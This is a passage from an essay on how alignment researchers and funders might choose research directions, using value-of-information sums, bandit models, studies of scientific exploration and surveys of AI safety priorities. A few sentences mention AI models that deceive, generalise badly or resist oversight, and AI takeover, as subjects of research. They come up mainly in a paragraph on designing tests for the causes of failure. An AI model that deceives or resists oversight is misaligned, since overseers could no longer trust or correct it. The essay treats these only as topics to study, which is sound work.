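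Suppose that continuing does 100 units of good if alignment is easy and none if it is hard, while stopping does 50 units either way. If alignment has a 60% chance of being easy, continuing does 60 units of good on average, compared with 50 for stopping. Knowing whether alignment is easy before choosing would raise the average to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, so that knowledge is worth 20 units, a third of the expected value of continuing without it.

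But this assumes that companies and governments would stop if the news were bad. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they would, the information is worth 5. The same problem affects ordinary pilots. A team that would switch to B only half the time after an encouraging result gets 1.7 from the 80% pilot instead of 3.4. Teams can guard against this by writing down, before they start, which result would make them change direction, and by skipping the pilot if they can't name one.

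Advocates of measuring how hard alignment is reply that clear evidence would make people more willing to act, because governments and rival companies would all know that the others had seen it. That is plausible if the evidence is dramatic. An individual researcher can also use the result to choose a direction before any government acts, since some directions help only if alignment is easy and others only if it is hard.

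Experiments on current models may not provide the answer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people could still understand what the models of its time were doing by reviewing their work, so those models hadn't yet posed the hard problem of overseeing systems that people can't follow. This may be starting to change, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Until it does, good results may show only that oversight is easy when people can follow what a model is doing. Carnehl and Schneider's model has a related weakness. Its random path never jumps, so a nearby answer is always informative. But if AI systems start to behave differently once they pass some level of ability, results from just below that level may be a poor guide to what happens above it.

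Suppose current models pass a safety test 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard, because most of the serious failures appear only in stronger models. A pass raises the chance that alignment is easy from 60% to only 63%. A fail lowers it to 43%, which is enough to favour stopping, but fails are rare. Even if everyone would act on the result, the test is worth 1 unit out of a possible 20.

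Researchers should look for the causes of failure rather than failure itself, since deception or a tendency to generalise badly might appear in small systems long before it becomes dangerous. If models failed a test for these causes 50% of the time when alignment was hard and 10% of the time when it was easy, the test would be worth 7. To find such a test, researchers may have to create the conditions for failure deliberately. They then have to show that ordinary training could create the same conditions, because training a model to deceive shows only that deception is possible.

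## When should a researcher try something new?

A pilot helps with one decision, but researchers make such decisions repeatedly. Statisticians model this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best so far is called exploitation, and playing another to learn about it is called exploration. For a researcher, each machine (or "arm") is a research direction, and each play (or "pull") is a few weeks or months of work.

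A crude rule is to play the best-looking arm 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. Someone who follows it keeps exploring at the same rate through the last day, when there is no time left to use what they learn.

### How the horizon changes the answer

Suppose a known direction yields 0.6 units of progress per period. A new one has a 40% chance of yielding 1 unit per period for ever and otherwise yields nothing, and one period of work reveals which. A researcher with T periods left who tries it gets T units if it works. If it doesn't, they return to the known direction for the remaining T − 1 periods. On average they get

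0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.6 × (T − 1) = 0.76T − 0.36,

compared with 0.6T for staying.

| Periods left | Try the new direction | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 7.24 | 6.00 |

The break-even point is 2.25 periods, so trying the new direction is worthwhile if at least three periods are left. The new direction usually fails and is the worse choice for any single period. It is still worth trying because the researcher can drop a failure after one period but keep a success for good.

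If the researcher learns nothing from the trial, this advantage disappears. The new direction then averages 0.4 per period for as long as the researcher stays with it, so trying it is never worthwhile, however long the horizon.

Slower trials need a longer horizon. With these numbers, a trial that takes k periods to give an answer breaks even if 2.25k periods remain when the trial starts. A four-month trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than nine months remain.

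### Two ways to score an arm

With many arms, there are too many possible sequences of choices to compare. An index instead gives each arm a score, so the researcher can work on the arm with the highest score.

The best-known rule is the Gittins index, from the 1970s. Suppose a researcher can permanently give up a research direction at any time in exchange for a guaranteed income. The direction's index is the income at which taking the exchange now is as good as working on the direction first, with the option to take the exchange later. An uncertain direction has an index above its average yield because the researcher can leave if it goes badly.

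In the example, let β be the chance that there will be another period after the current one. The index g of the new direction then satisfies

g = 0.4 + 0.6βg, so g = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6β).

If β is 0.9, the index is 0.87, well above the known direction's 0.6. If β is 0.5, the index is 0.57, so the researcher should stay with the known direction. The index equals 0.6 when β is 0.556, which means an average of 2.25 periods, the same break-even point as before.

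Always choosing the highest Gittins index is optimal if the arms are independent, an arm changes only when somebody plays it, and future rewards count for a constant fraction less each period. It is also hard to compute in realistic cases. The upper confidence bound (UCB) is much simpler. It scores each arm by an optimistic estimate of its yield. In the version that Auer and colleagues published in 2002, for rewards between 0 and 1, the score is

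average reward so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n),

where N is the total number of pulls and n is the number on this arm. The second term is a bonus for arms with few pulls, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a researcher has done 20 small projects in direction A, with an average reward of 0.6, and four in direction B, with an average of 0.4. A scores 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 and B scores 0.4 + 1.26 = 1.66, so the next project should be in B. If B continues to average 0.4, the researcher returns to A after eight more projects.

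The bonus is infinite for an arm that nobody has tried, so following the rule means trying every arm once before comparing any of them. That is reasonable for a website testing ten headlines, but a researcher who gave one month to each of forty alignment agendas would spend more than three years on this first step.

### What exploration was worth to protein labs

The most detailed evidence from real research comes from structural biology. *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) studied labs in a $1.3 billion US programme that worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins between 2000 and 2015. Each protein is a project, and each attempt to find its structure is a trial. The records cover 335,553 projects and 961,260 trials, of which 98% failed.

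Zhuo found that the four largest labs' choices from 2005 onward best fit a modified upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives a bonus for exploration and also favours recently tried projects. Zhuo then simulated the same labs without the exploration bonus, using a model of each trial's chance of success to decide which trials worked. In the simulation, the labs attempted 82% fewer projects, found 51% fewer structures and earned 57% fewer citations.

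In the lab that Zhuo describes most fully, output in the first simulated year was just as high without exploration as with it, so a manager who compared the two policies after a year would have seen no benefit from exploring. Without exploration, output then declined steadily as the lab ran out of projects it already knew were promising.

A later version, *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025), has more mixed results. It measures success by what each lab seemed to value, such as novelty and medical importance, instead of by structures and citations. The table shows how total reward would have changed if three of the labs had replaced their apparent rule with a simpler one. "Explore, then commit" means giving every project a trial and then concentrating on the most promising ones. The fourth lab's records have too many missing or inconsistent dates for a reliable comparison.

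| Simulated rule | California lab | Illinois lab | New Jersey lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | +25% | −71% | −65% |
| Explore, then commit | +28% | −43% | −46% |

Never exploring wasn't the best rule at any lab, but at the California lab it beat what the lab seems to have done. That lab faced a different problem, since it averaged 9.3 trials per project and the others averaged about two. Four labs are too few for Zhuo to explain why the best rule varied. The size of the benefit therefore doesn't carry over from one protein lab to another, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold in alignment.

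Exploration was more useful when the labs' estimates were poor. In another simulation, where the Illinois lab knew every project's true chance of success from the start, pure exploitation earned 55% more than the exploring rule. With the largest errors Zhuo added to the estimates, pure exploitation earned 36% less than the exploring rule. The simulated lab didn't update its estimates in these runs, so the exploring rule probably did better with large errors because it spread trials more widely. This gives alignment researchers some reason to spread their effort, since their estimates are also poor.

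All these results depend on the model that determines which trials succeed. Zhuo fitted it to the labs' records and simulated only projects that some lab had attempted, so the results can't show what the labs missed by never considering other proteins.

### Exploring, focusing and changing field

Researchers' careers offer broader but weaker evidence. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful work. For scientists, they measured success by citations over ten years. They measured exploration by how evenly people divided their work among topics or styles.

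Hot streaks tended to begin when people moved from exploring to focusing. The chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on many topics before concentrating on electrospray ionization, which won him a Nobel prize. The chance that a streak began at such a shift was above the baseline by 19.2% for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. A streak was less likely than average to start during exploration that didn't lead to a focused period, or during focus without earlier exploration.

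This resembles the explore-then-commit rule, but Liu and colleagues stress that the evidence is correlational and the effect modest. Success may also cause the focus, because a scientist who has just found something important will write several papers about it, and those papers will be both similar and highly cited. The sample includes only people with fairly long careers, so it leaves out those who explored, found nothing and quit. Liu and colleagues also found that the topic people eventually focused on was less likely to be the most recent, the most cited or the most popular of those they had explored.

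In studies of individual papers, researchers seem to do better when they stay close to their previous work. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further a paper or patent departs from its authors' previous work, the less impact it tends to have, which they call the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, and raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialization is associated with about 25% more citations per paper, though the advantage is smaller later in a career.

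A penalty on the first papers after a change of direction doesn't show that the change was a mistake. In the example above, the new direction yields an average of 0.4 in its first period, a third less than the known one, even with ten periods left, when trying it is clearly right. To find out whether a change was worthwhile, somebody would have to follow the researcher's whole career, including any return to the old topic after a failure.

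*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate outside their previous discipline are less likely to be admitted. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work later. But the admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who published in the new field. Someone entering alignment from physics may therefore gain a lot from one short project with an established alignment researcher who could then recommend them.

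Staying in touch with several areas may also make a later change easier. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research areas more. The variety may have made changing easier, or physicists who like to change areas may have gained varied knowledge and contacts by doing so.

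### Where alignment departs from the model

A protein lab knows whether it has found a structure, but an alignment researcher usually has only a proxy for success, such as a paper or a better score. Suppose a six-month project yields a publishable result 70% of the time if its direction is valuable and 50% of the time if it is worthless. If the direction has a 40% chance of being valuable, as in the example, one publishable result raises that chance to only 48%. The researcher needs a chance of at least 60% to prefer the new direction to the known one, which takes three publishable results in a row. The trial therefore lasts at least eighteen months instead of six.

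The problem is worse if the researcher treats publication as the reward, because a bandit rule will then efficiently lead them to the direction that is easiest to publish in.

Standard bandit rules also assume that playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. The protein labs could do better because they used past results to predict how similar molecules would behave. Alignment directions overlap too. If a probe for deception fails because it detects only the wording of a lie, other probes trained on the same examples will probably fail as well. A researcher can therefore learn about several directions from one well-chosen trial, and needn't try each of forty agendas. But because directions overlap, several of them can fail for the same reason, and a researcher learns hardly more from three such failures than from one.

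Switching also takes time. If a researcher has to spend one period learning the new field, producing nothing, before the trial can begin, the break-even point rises from 2.25 periods to 7. A short preparation period can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the odds of success. An alignment researcher may need little time to move between two kinds of experiment on language models, but a year or more to move from those experiments to mathematical theory.

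Finally, a bandit problem starts with a fixed set of arms, but researchers have to invent many of their options and may learn of the best one only while working on something else.

### How much time to spend searching

Some people who advise donors and researchers argue that almost everyone explores too little. One reason they give is that exploration becomes more valuable as a community gains money and people. Finding a direction that is 20% better is worth little to one person, but a lot to a funder who can then move a hundred researchers into it. This argument holds only if the better direction has room for that many researchers and the funder acts on the finding.

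Their other argument is that the best projects are many times better than typical ones. Suppose the share of projects better than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). When α is 1, projects twice as good are half as common, and when α is 2 they are a quarter as common. The best of n projects is then typically about n^(1/α) times as good as a single random one. If someone spends a fraction s of their time examining projects and the rest working on the best one they find, their output is proportional to

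s^(1/α) × (1 − s),

which is highest when s = 1 ÷ (1 + α). They should spend a third of their time searching if α is 2, half if α is 1, and two thirds if α is 0.5.

If projects are more alike, a researcher should spend much less time searching. Suppose the projects' values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and examining each project takes 1% of the available time. The best plan is then to examine about eight and spend the other 92% of the time working. The advice to spend most of one's effort searching therefore depends on extreme differences between projects, and nobody has measured such differences for alignment research.

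The calculation also assumes that the searcher can recognize the best project after examining it, despite the optimizer's curse. The advocates' models usually leave out other factors, such as harmful projects and diminishing returns as more people join a direction. One advocate concluded that more than half of all effort should go into searching, but gave that conclusion only a 45% chance of being right.

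### Why new models reopen old questions

In a standard bandit, an arm's payout rate never changes, so someone who has tested an arm thoroughly needn't test it again. But the usefulness of an alignment method can change with each new generation of models. Monitoring written reasoning can become less useful, while a test for strategic deception becomes more useful once models are capable of it. An idea that failed on an older model may also work on a newer one.

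In a restless bandit, the arms change by themselves, and no simple index is optimal in general. One remedy is to discount old results or ignore those from before a certain date. For example, a researcher could count only projects that used the latest two generations of models. Directions that looked thoroughly explored would then have few trials that count, and UCB would again give them a large bonus.

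In the horizon example, if a new generation of models cuts the known direction's yield from 0.6 to 0.45, the new direction is worth trying with only two periods left instead of three.

Machine learning went through a much larger change of this kind starting in 2013, when deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before that. For each year up to 2022, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their previous ones.

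Before 2013, staying close to their earlier work made no clear difference to researchers' citations. Afterwards, an extra 10 points of similarity to their earlier work was associated with a fall of about 2 percentile points in a paper's citation rank, after allowing for past performance and collaborators, but also with about 0.3 more papers per year at those conferences. Researchers who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly.

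The citation effect is small, and the study covers a single upheaval. A new language model usually changes much less than deep learning did. But Bao and colleagues do identify a danger for established alignment researchers, who may not notice that the newest models have made their method less relevant if they can still publish regularly with it.

Frequent change can also weaken the case for exploring, because a discovery may soon be out of date. Suppose a trial takes three months and a new model makes the answer obsolete after six. The researcher can use the answer for only two periods, however many years remain before AI becomes dangerous. With the original numbers, the trial isn't worth running. Frequent new models are therefore a reason to prefer quick trials and questions whose answers should still hold after the next release, such as why a kind of training produces deception.

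### If advanced AI arrives soon

For much alignment research, the horizon ends when people hand important decisions to very capable AI, or when AI takes over most alignment research. Researchers plan partly around when they expect this to happen. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, now focuses more on research that can help within 18 months. This is a planning period rather than a forecast, but it leaves little room for slow trials. Under the four-ninths rule from the example, a team with 18 months should run no trial longer than eight months, while a team with ten years could run one for more than four years.

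The main argument for near-term work is that only methods that are ready in time will help, so researchers should improve the ones that already work. A theory that matures in 2035 may be too late. Near-term work can also show results on the models that companies are about to release.

Researchers with a short horizon can still explore if they can do it quickly. If AI tools reduce a three-month trial to a week, a researcher with one year left can try more ideas than a researcher with three years could before. This only helps in directions where researchers can recognize an answer quickly. AI can write and run an experiment on a probe in an afternoon, but the researcher may still need months to decide whether the result matters.

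People are also uncertain about the horizon, and the most likely date can be misleading. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only one period is left and a 40% chance that ten are. The average is 4.6 periods. Trying the new direction is worth 3.14 on average and staying is worth 2.76, even though the trial will probably be wasted. If the trial took four periods to give an answer, trying would be worth only 2.70, and staying would be better.

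This assumes that a unit of progress is equally valuable in both cases. Progress may matter more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to prepare. In the one-period trial, staying becomes better if a unit of progress does more than about four times as much good in the short case as in the long one. But some researchers can do little in the short case whatever they choose. A student who needs two years of training should plan mainly for futures that leave time to finish it.

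AI could also make it more valuable to know the right direction. Suppose there are two periods left, and in the second a company can assign thousands of AI systems to whichever direction looks best. In the original example, a trial isn't worthwhile with two periods left, but it becomes worthwhile if the second period is more than 1.25 times as productive as the first. If the second is ten times as productive, trying the new direction is worth 8.0 and staying is worth 6.6.

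The same AI systems might be able to test the new direction almost instantly at the start of the second period. In that case the researcher should stay with the known direction now and leave the test to them, which is worth 8.2. So people who expect a large AI workforce soon have most reason to explore questions that those systems won't be able to settle quickly. Which problems matter may be one such question, since models have so far matched experienced researchers' judgement less well on choosing research than on running experiments. Other questions need long real-world trials, such as watching how an organisation's staff use a monitoring tool over a year. Both kinds of question take time to settle, so a researcher with a short horizon would have to start on them now.

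## What happens when many researchers choose the same way?

The methods described so far are advice for individual researchers. Advice that is good for each researcher can still be bad for the field if everyone follows it at once.

Suppose n people working in direction A produce 10 × ln(1 + n) units of progress, and n people in direction B produce 8 × ln(1 + n). Because of the logarithm, each newcomer adds less than the one before. A produces more than B with the same number of people, so researchers who rank the directions without considering how many people already work in each will put A first. The table shows what a hundred researchers produce in total.

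| People in A | People in B | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 46.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 64.3 |
| 56 | 44 | 70.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 36.9 |

If everyone follows the ranking, the hundredth person in A adds 0.1 units, while the first person in B would have added 5.5. Moving ten people from A to B recovers most of the loss. The exact split matters much less, since an even split is almost as good as the best one.

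A neglectedness score can correct the crowding. With these returns, one more person adds about 10 ÷ (1 + n) units in A and 8 ÷ (1 + n) in B, where n is the number of people already working there. If all hundred are in A, A scores about 0.1 and B scores 8. If people move one at a time and check the current numbers first, the scores become roughly equal when 56 people are in A and 44 are in B, and nobody has a reason to move again.

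The correction fails when people rely on old headcounts. Suppose the only headcount comes from an annual survey, which shows 100 people in A and none in B. All 100 move to B because it is neglected, and the field's output falls from 46 to 37 units a year. After the next survey, they all move back to A for the same reason. If this continues, output averages 41.5 units a year, less than the 46 the field would produce if everyone ignored neglectedness and stayed in A.

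It helps if people move at different times. If a random tenth of the field reconsiders each year, the split reaches 59 and 41 after five years, and output is again about 71. Researchers could also choose at random, each picking A with a probability of 56%. Output would then average only about 0.1 units less than with the best split. This wouldn't require coordination, but somebody would have to know the right probability.

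### How credit can divide the work

Philosophers of science call this problem the division of cognitive labour. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. They all agree that the X-rays give any single chemist the better chance, so they all use them. But only the models would have worked in this case, so the chemists never find the structure.

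In one of Kitcher's formulas, n people using a method succeed with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k is how strongly it responds to extra people. Say there are 50 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure. With 28 people on X-rays and 22 on models, it has a 74% chance.

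Kitcher argues that chemists who care only about winning a prize may come close to this split without aiming for it. A chemist's chance of winning is the chance that their method works, divided by the number of people using it. If all 50 use X-rays, each has a 1% chance, and the first to switch to models would have nearly 3%. Chemists keep switching until 33 use X-rays and 17 use models, which gives the community a 73% chance of success.

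Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why science gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, which is often not the case in alignment. If two teams use different methods and find the same hidden goal in a model, the second result makes the first more trustworthy. A rule that rewards only the first team will therefore produce too little checking.

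Alignment researchers who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe may be more like the high-minded chemists than the prize-seekers. The pursuit of credit gives them less reason to leave a crowded direction, so they need to ask what one more person would add to it. Kitcher thought this question belonged to an altruistic ideal of rationality, quite different from the usual ideal of following the best-supported method.

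### When researchers can't see each other

In these models, everyone knows how many people work on each project. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when they don't. They scattered 500 simulated researchers over a 35-by-35 surface and let each see only colleagues within a certain distance. Two projects offered the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that chance.

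When all the researchers could see each other, they divided themselves well between the two projects. When they could see only as far as 12 units, a range that included about 185 colleagues, most chose the easier project, although the best split would have put more people on the harder one. When they could see less than 7 units, or about 60 colleagues, nobody worked on the harder project. Each researcher counted only the colleagues they could see, so the easier project looked less crowded than it was.

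Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers could fix this by treating the people they know as a sample of the field. Colleagues tend to work on similar things, so the sample is biased, and few people know how large the field is. In alignment, companies also do unpublished work, so a student who counts papers could easily conclude that a topic is neglected when several companies have teams on it.

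People may also disagree about how hard a project is. In the simulations, this disagreement led 1% to 12% of the 500 researchers to choose the wrong project, always the easier one. With only 50 researchers, about 17% erred the other way, toward the harder project. It is therefore hard to predict even the direction of the error in a small field.

### Agreeing too soon

Researchers can also converge because they share results quickly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At first they put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it. All four hear both results, and even the most optimistic now gives the new treatment only a 46%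 chance of being better. They all return to the old treatment, which can't teach them anything about the new one, so they never discover the mistake.

On Zollman's figures, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had known only their own result, they would still have given the treatment a 56% chance and run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups with different patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results reached the right answer fastest, but were also the most likely to give up on the better option. Groups in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. Among all possible six-person networks, the chance of success ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and a small gain in reliability sometimes took much more time. An alignment team with a deadline might reasonably accept the lower chance of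 success to get an answer sooner.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the benefit of sharing less doesn't hold up across changes in the model's settings. Zollman's own example, in which each test misleads 40% of the time, shows why it might not. Two such tests both mislead in 16% of cases. If the researchers ran larger tests that misled only 10% of the time, both would mislead in 1% of cases, and there would be little reason to hide results. Philosophers have often cited the bacterial theory of ulcers as a real case of researchers agreeing too soon, but others who re-examined the medical literature dispute that free communication was to blame.

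The more durable idea is that a field needs diversity only for a while. According to passages from Zollman's 2010 paper in the reference note *transient diversity*, people can keep exploring different options if they see fewer results or hold stubborn opinions. If they do both, they stay divided for too long and do worse than with either alone. Alignment researchers already hold plenty of stubborn opinions, so limiting how many results they see could easily be a mistake.

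### Searching unknown territory

Kitcher's chemists choose between two known methods, but in 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modelled researchers who have to find out which approaches exist. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes the framework as a landscape that researchers can see only by exploring it. Each point is a way of doing research, and its height is how much researchers can learn from it. In the simulations, "mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did far better than "followers", who preferred them.

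In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors in this work and argued that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy. If good approaches lie close together, for example, a researcher may do better by working near a colleague's success than by avoiding it. The landscape models therefore only weakly support telling alignment researchers to be different for its own sake.

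In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues tested strategies for collective search on real data. Like Foster's group, they treated a research problem as a possible link between two chemicals. From millions of biomedical papers and patents, they inferred how scientists typically choose which links to test, then simulated thousands of alternative strategies on part of the network. The typical strategy, which builds on what is known about important molecules, was efficient while the network was new. Once the network matured, riskier strategies were much more efficient, and publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery.

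These results concern how fast scientists fill in the network, not how useful each link is. They also don't imply that every field should take more risks. By this account, building outward from a few central topics may work well in a young field, and much of alignment is still young. Spreading out probably makes more sense for topics that already have hundreds of papers.

### When concentration is right

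In a second version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises slowly with the first few people, faster once it has a critical mass, and then levels off. Suppose each of the two methods needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success. A community of 50 can then fully staff both and has an 80% chance of finding the structure. But if each method needs all 50 people, splitting them evenly gives a 40% chance, while putting everyone on the better method gives 50%.

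The need for a critical mass can also keep people on the wrong method. If each method needs 20 people, a lone chemist who leaves X-rays has about a 0.2% chance of the prize, compared with 1% for staying. Nobody leaves, although the community would gain a lot if 20 did. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can solve this by moving their whole group. With these numbers, six people who move together each have a 1.1% chance, and others then have a reason to follow. Neglectedness scores miss this opportunity because they estimate the effect of adding one person at a time. A funder who wants to open a new alignment direction may do better to hire a small team than to give one grant a year for six years.

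People who work on the same problem can also share tools and check each other's results. If one person spends a year building a realistic test environment for AI agents, nine colleagues can use it, whereas people working on different problems may each have to build their own. Replication is especially valuable in alignment because a company might rely on a single published result when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

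### How alignment spreads its effort

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of research agendas, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on this approach, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted. One more person would increase the total by 3.3% if it is 30 and by 1.7% if it is 60, so this uncertainty alone can change a neglectedness score by a factor of two. The estimate is also a year old, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved toward practical safety work, so the figure may be out of date.

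All three publications in that entry have at least one author from the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. This fits the impression that a few companies lead the approach, but three publications are too few to confirm it.

Funding can concentrate a field more than staffing does, because a single funder's staff can apply the same criteria to hundreds of applicants. For years, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

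In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers concerned with AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival were asked to name up to three sub-fields that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which came 10th of 14 options. Advocacy was among the most popular options, as was policy and governance. 43 of the 59 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2.

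These answers describe changes people want, not how the field divides its effort now. Someone can believe alignment is the most important problem and still think the next dollar would do more elsewhere. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. If every funder responded by moving money to the same few sub-fields this year, they could overshoot like the hundred researchers above.

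The leaders also disagreed. Those who expected AI that could do over 90% of today's jobs by 2032 tended to favour more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later tended to favour less. An average doesn't show this split, and both groups may be right to act on their own forecasts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a broader base, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it doesn't rank its topics. It sorts research into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. It marks some priorities as critical, including preventing misuse, safety for models anyone can download, and methods for overseeing AI that resists oversight. A funder with money for one project would still have to choose, and the contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise, according to the conclusion.

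An unranked list is less likely to lead everyone to choose the same problem. It can also separate how urgent a problem is from how much more research would help. On AI-generated sexual abuse material, for example, the contributors judge the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove, so another researcher might add little, however urgent the problem is. But a process that looks for broad agreement will tend to leave out directions that only a few people believe in, some of which may be neglected.

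### Did shared rubrics cause it?

Even if alignment research is concentrated, some of that concentration may be correct, and scoring rubrics may contribute little to it. Researchers use the same public models, apply to the same employers and learn from the same mentors. They also react to the same events, so a new kind of misbehaviour in a popular model will attract many of them at once. The two interpretability pivots, for instance, followed from arguments and shared experience rather than a scoring table.

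Critch's scores, Hendrycks and Woodside's dots, and the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues favour different areas. People who used all three rubrics would probably spread out more than people who ignored them, so the danger comes mainly from everybody using the same rubric.

Selection, persuasion and independent judgement could each have produced the answers to the February survey, and it is hard to separate them. A critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views. The organisers had also given them essays that argued for prioritising the risk of people using AI to take over, and then reported their answers as agreement among leaders. One of the organisers replied that attendees had voted for many of those essays themselves and that many had probably answered before reading them. Other commenters named groups whose strongest critics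 of the prevailing view might have been missing from the survey.

Researchers could test whether a published ranking changes what people work on by comparing areas just above and just below its cut-off. Areas on either side of the cut-off for O'Brien and colleagues' top 15 had almost the same score, so they should have grown at similar rates if nobody paid attention to the list. If papers and grants increased much faster in the areas just above the cut-off, that would suggest the list had an effect. The handful of areas near one cut-off would give only weak evidence, but combining several rankings could give more.

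### AI as a common adviser

Researchers increasingly ask AI models which ideas to pursue, and a few models now advise people across many fields. The largest study of AI's effect on topic choice is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. It then placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how much of that space a batch of papers covered.

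Scientists who used AI clustered more than scientists who didn't. Batches of AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers did, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of sub-fields. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by 4.63%.

They also seem to build on each other less. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which people work on a popular topic without engaging with each other's work and sometimes duplicate it.

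Individual scientists have good reasons to join such a crowd. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of the difference may come from which scientists adopt AI, although the pattern also held among scientists with similar early careers. Of the explanations Hao and colleagues checked, the amount of available data seemed to matter most. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI. The study can't prove that AI caused the narrowing, and most of its evidence comes from older machine-learning methods, not chatbots. It also leaves out computer science, and therefore most alignment research.

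*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, and that the benefit depends heavily on how researchers use it. Papers that adapted AI to the needs of a field tended to score especially high on both measures. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, because many papers can each depart from past work in the same direction.

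*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI pulls research towards whatever people can quantify. Developers train and test AI systems against numerical scores, so problems with a convenient score are easier to hand over to them. In the paper's example, an AI system searching for better battery materials can look for one that conducts ions well, because researchers can compute that, but somebody still has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture or recycling. In alignment, the same pull would worsen the streetlight effect that proxy tasks already encourage.

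Bisht and colleagues also tested whether different models suggest different ideas. They gave 12 leading models from four companies the text of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. In materials science, suggestions from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 for repeated suggestions from the same model. Ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and one suggestion from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

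Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity partly to training on human preferences, which rewards familiar answers, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Scientists usually start from different papers and remember different failures, though ten who had to extend the same paper might also have similar ideas. Thousands of people, however, can put the same question to the same model. A researcher who gets the same answer from three models has also learned less from their agreement than it seems.

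### Keeping choices apart, and what it costs

A funder can reserve a share of its money for directions that don't rank first. In the opening example, reserving 20 of the 100 places for direction B raises total progress from 46 to 68. If B turns out to be worthless, the field loses only about 5% of what it would have produced with everyone in A, because the last 20 people in a crowded direction add little. Reserving places works less well if each direction needs a minimum number of people, since 20 places spread over ten directions leave two people in each. Applicants may also describe ordinary projects as unusual to qualify.

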